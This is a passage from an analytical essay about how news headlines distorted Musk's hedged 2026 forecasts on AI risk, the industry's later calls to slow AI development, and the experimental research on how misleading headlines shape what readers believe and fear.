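These critics have interests too, so their claims deserve the same scrutiny as Musk's forecasts. Ibrahim works for one of Musk's competitors, and Bersin's page promotes an AI product for HR departments and a book about how AI gives people superpowers.

### The quarrel

About 55 minutes in, the conversation turned to politics and became an argument that lasted almost half an hour. Minton Beddoes said the sudden cuts to American foreign aid had almost certainly caused deaths, and Musk insisted the number was "zero". They disagreed about whether Europe is dangerous. Musk told her that people hate the media far more than they hate him.

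Gizmodo had good material for its story about Musk's quarrel with Minton Beddoes, but a report about AI could leave the quarrel out without distorting what he said on that subject. The quarrel does help in judging him as a forecaster. When Minton Beddoes told him that violent crime is lower in Britain than in America, he offered to take her on a tour instead of producing other figures. Gizmodo omitted his admission that he had got "a little too involved in politics", which fits badly with its portrait of a man who concedes nothing.

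### After July

Within ten days of the recording, slowing AI down had become a respectable position in the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace. The dilemma is that every company might be better off if they all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind.

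On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) both reported Musk's comment as support for a slowdown. That seems fair, although three words don't commit him to much and leave open what his own company would do. A few days later, at the All-In Summit, Musk was joking again that everyone dies one day anyway.

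In October Musk talked to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The Russian state news site Vesti quotes him, in translation, as saying there is "some probability" that AI could become a threat to humanity's existence, but that he can't do anything to stop it. Vesti wrote in its headline that AI "may" threaten humanity. Lenta.ru, another Russian site, wrote in its headline that Musk "called" AI an existential threat, and put "may" only in the description. Coverage of his July forecasts also dropped his hedges, which made him sound more certain about progress. Here the omission makes him sound more frightened.

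### The stop button again

In July, Musk said that perhaps, even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". Seven weeks later he supported slowing down. He may have changed his mind, but the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

Someone can reasonably want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop. A slower pace would only postpone the abundance Musk expects, whereas a stop button would prevent it.

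Musk was also talking about himself when he told Minton Beddoes, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." As evidence, he said that his own attempts to restrain the industry had sped it up. In Huxiu's translation of the October interview, he makes almost the same argument, that no individual can halt the race alone, so it is better to take part than to watch. The argument doesn't address whether all the companies could slow down together, which is what Amodei was asking for.

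Even so, Amodei's proposal in September went further than the competitor review discussed in July. Review would delay a model's release by a week or two, but the company could keep training the next one in the meantime. Amodei wanted to slow the improvement itself. Musk's account of his own past had also shifted. In July he played down the 2023 letter as something he had signed along with 500 others. On 13 September, Vesti ran a headline about him reminding people of his long-standing warning about AI.

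Musk's later statements can't prove what he meant in July, but they suggest that his stop-button remark expressed an occasional doubt about ending AI altogether rather than opposition to any attempt to restrain it. Anyone who had watched the full interview, with its four hedges and its plan for pausing dangerous models, could have accepted "Dario is right" without much surprise, but it must have baffled readers of the cnyes text, in which he would absolutely never press the button.

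## Whether such headlines change what readers believe

Nobody appears to have studied what readers believed after seeing the Musk coverage. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other headlines, mostly about crime, health and politics, with a few about AI. These experiments are relevant to two possible effects of reading that Musk warns people will "face extinction by 2036": the reader may get a wrong idea of what Musk thinks, and may also become more afraid of AI.

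### People who read the whole article

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that stress a minor point of their article. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 Australian students read made-up news stories. In one, burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term. Half the students saw a headline about the downward trend, and the other half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students who had seen misleading headlines averaged 46%, compared with 58% for the rest.

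The students still drew sensible conclusions from the factual stories. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), the mismatch with the headline was obvious enough for readers to correct for it. The pattern was reversed for opinion pieces, where the headline made no difference to what students remembered but, according to Big Think, swayed their views on genetically modified food and fluoride in drinking water.

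Ingham's article in Business Matters closely resembles the burglary story. Its headline has AI surpassing human intelligence "within five years", and Musk's "may" appears directly below. The experiment suggests that some people who read both will forget the "may". But the opinion pieces may be a better comparison, because a forecast, unlike the burglary story, gives readers no statistics to check the headline against. A reader could remember Musk's words accurately and still think he was more certain than he was.

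*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane, 2022) reports two experiments with American adults, both larger than the study of 51 students. In the first, 629 people saw either a full story about white wine and skin cancer or only its headline. When the headline was accurate, people who read the full article scored 0.73 points higher on three questions about its content than people who saw only the headline. When the headline was exaggerated ("White wine has a scary link to skin cancer"), reading the article made almost no difference to their scores.

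The second experiment, with 1,674 people and three other stories, was more encouraging. Across all participants, an exaggerated headline lowered scores on the same kind of questions by 0.37 points out of three. The drop was only 0.19 among those who read the whole article, so it must have been around 0.55 among those who saw just the headline. Reading the whole article removed most of the error, but not all. Part of the 0.55-point gap is unsurprising, since an accurate headline gives people some of the answers.

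One of those three stories resembles the "extinction by 2036" headline. Researchers had eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice, and the exaggerated headline left out the percentage, much as IBTimes UK left out Musk's 10 to 20%. The published results combine the three stories, so they don't show how much leaving out the percentage misled readers.

Reading the full article helps only if the article is accurate. The articles in these experiments were, but NDTV repeated in its text that Musk "maintains" the 10 to 20% estimate. The experiments probably understate how many careful readers such reports mislead.

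Ecker and colleagues also found that a headline can affect how people see someone it isn't about. In their second experiment, 47 students read crime reports with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the culprit, they rated pictures of victims and others on the side of justice less favourably. If a story that combined Musk's interview with OpenAI's break-in shows his face under a headline about a "control crisis", readers may partly blame him for OpenAI's test, even if the text gets the dates right.

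### People who see only the headline

Many people never open the article. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts and found that in about 75% of shares, the person had not clicked the link first. People shared without clicking more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own politics.

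The data cover American users from 2017 to 2020 and, according to Penn State, only links that people had shared more than 100 times. Some of those who didn't click may have read the story elsewhere. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites an older estimate that 59% of the links shared on Twitter were never clicked. That is a proportion of links, not people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

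If the Facebook pattern still holds, most people who shared the "extinction by 2036" story had not opened it. But they would often have seen more than the headline, because a shared link usually comes with a short description. IBTimes UK's description contained a milder claim, "powerless by 2036", a line or two below the false headline, though we don't know how many people noticed the difference.

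The title of The Economist's short clip, which includes the words "will no longer be in control", is less wrong but in some ways a harder case, because people who see the title have to play the video to hear Musk say "unlikely".

People may also have shared the gloomier versions more, since *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that pattern for news in general. Nobody has published counts that would show whether headlines about extinction were shared more than headlines about abundance in this case.

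### How much a "may" matters

Readers notice hedges but don't distinguish between them very finely. A British Psychological Society article (BPS, 2017) describes a study in which a team led by Adams asked people how strongly different headlines claimed that one thing causes another. Participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable. All three weakened the claim to about the level of a statement that two things merely occur together.

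This makes the change from "may" to "will" in Ingham's headline more serious than it looks. Kanchwala's switch between "may" and "could" in her report on the end of money probably made no difference to readers.

The result is also a reason to write "Musk guesses" instead of copying his "may", because readers might take "may" to mean that he was hardly predicting anything. This is an extrapolation, since the study was about causes, not forecasts.

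### Fear of AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on headlines about AI catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

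The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers found no consistent sign that these headlines made people care less about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in the second study rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after the correction and didn't recur in the third study.

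Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years", the same period Minton Beddoes asked about. People considered the catastrophic outcomes less likely than the immediate harms.

One headline about extinction by 2036 would therefore probably make a reader slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and more worried about jobs. The effect should be smaller than in the experiments, where people saw five such headlines in a row.

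The experiments can't show how much of that fear comes from the distortion, because Hoes and Gilardi compared frightening headlines with no headlines at all. Nobody in their studies saw an accurate version of the same story. An accurate headline about Musk's old estimate of up to 20% might frighten people just as much. In that case, IBTimes UK's main effect on its readers would have been to mislead them about Musk.

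The date in the headline may alarm readers less than the headline writer hoped. In a March 2024 survey experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the later ones. People may react differently to a date for their own death, but the result gives no reason to think that "by 2036" made the headline much scarier.

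Longer exposure can have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard talk and discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs.

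The Harvard attendees had chosen to come, and there was no control group, so the rise may not apply to other people. They also heard arguments for an hour or more, unlike someone reading a headline. The survey question also treated "extinction or severe disempowerment" as one outcome, so someone who shares Musk's apparent view, that people will lose control but live well, could have given a high number without expecting anyone to die.

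In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding out what works, but also in having a new strategy to offer.

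*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. A minister might react to a week of such headlines even if most voters don't.

### Readers who don't believe it

Readers may discount sensational headlines. Munger and colleagues (2019) gave people the same article on American jobs figures under either a plain or an emotional headline (*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning*). In two samples, of 1,608 and 1,303 people, the emotional headlines had no detectable effect on what readers learned, their trust in the media or their feelings about the two major parties. The second sample was recruited through Facebook advertisements, and 31% of its participants dropped out when they had to open the article,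 so that result is less reliable.

Munger's team changed "Trump economic policies working" to "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!", which is more excitable but makes the same claim about the economy. The finding is therefore more reassuring about a headline's tone than about a changed claim, such as IBTimes UK's "extinction by 2036". Gizmodo's headline about Musk melting down is closer to what the team tested, and the experiment suggests that it did little to stop people learning from the article.

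Even headlines that change a claim may not change readers' attitudes. The Engaging News Project mentions earlier research in which headlines about genes causing disease had little effect on how strongly people believed that genes determine our lives.

But not everyone is sceptical of clickbait. Luca, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *You Won't Believe Our Results! But They Might*, asked 1,537 Italian Facebook users to choose an article to read, and told some of them that accurate answers about its subject could win them €250. If people thought clickbait was unreliable, the prize should have made them less likely to choose it. Younger and better educated people chose clickbait less often when offered the prize, but older and less educated people chose it more often. Luca and colleagues conclude that some readers prefer clickbait because they trust it. The participants were recruited through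 a Facebook advertisement and 72% were women, so the exact proportions are a poor guide to the general public.

Some of IBTimes UK's readers will therefore have doubted the extinction headline, and others may have believed it more readily than a dull one. Scepticism protects readers less from the title of the clip, because The Economist is known for being careful and they have little reason to doubt it.

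### Looking it up, or asking a machine

A reader who doubts a headline can search for the story, but the results depend partly on the search terms. According to *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), people who search with a headline's vocabulary tend to get poorer results and are more likely to believe a false story. Someone who types "Musk extinction 2036" will probably find more pages with the same claim, while "Musk Economist full interview" should lead to the recording. Prior belief may explain part of the pattern, since people who already believe a headline are more likely to copy its words.

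Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) also found in *The Power of Framing* that how a headline frames a story influences what people search for next. The influence was modest and faded over time, so one misleading headline is unlikely to misdirect a reader's searches for long.

Other readers ask AI assistants about the news, and the answers are often flawed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in less than 25%.

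This makes CEOInterviews.AI's mistake over the 10 to 20% look fairly ordinary. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists inaccurate attribution and an over-confident tone among the faults of AI assistants. The comparison is loose, because the assistants had to find their own sources, while the transcript site already had the whole conversation, which should have made its task easier.

The figures are also more than a year old, and the models have improved a lot since. They were already improving in 2025. ASIS International notes that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the comparable part of the new one. The broadcasters judged the answers, not their effect on readers, so the study doesn't show how many people would have believed the mistakes.

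### How someone could find out

Researchers could test the Musk headlines directly and fairly cheaply. They could show people the same article under either "Face Extinction by 2036" or an accurate headline, then ask what chance of extinction Musk gave and when he gave it. They could also ask about readers' own fears to see whether the wording changed those, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

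Ordinary opinion polls are much less suited to measuring this, even when the timing is good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, finishing the day before Minton Beddoes interviewed Musk. It had also interviewed 1,241 of them in the previous wave, so it could return to the same people and look for changes. But OpenAI announced its break-in two days after the survey closed, and a later poll could not separate the effect of that news from that of anything Musk said.
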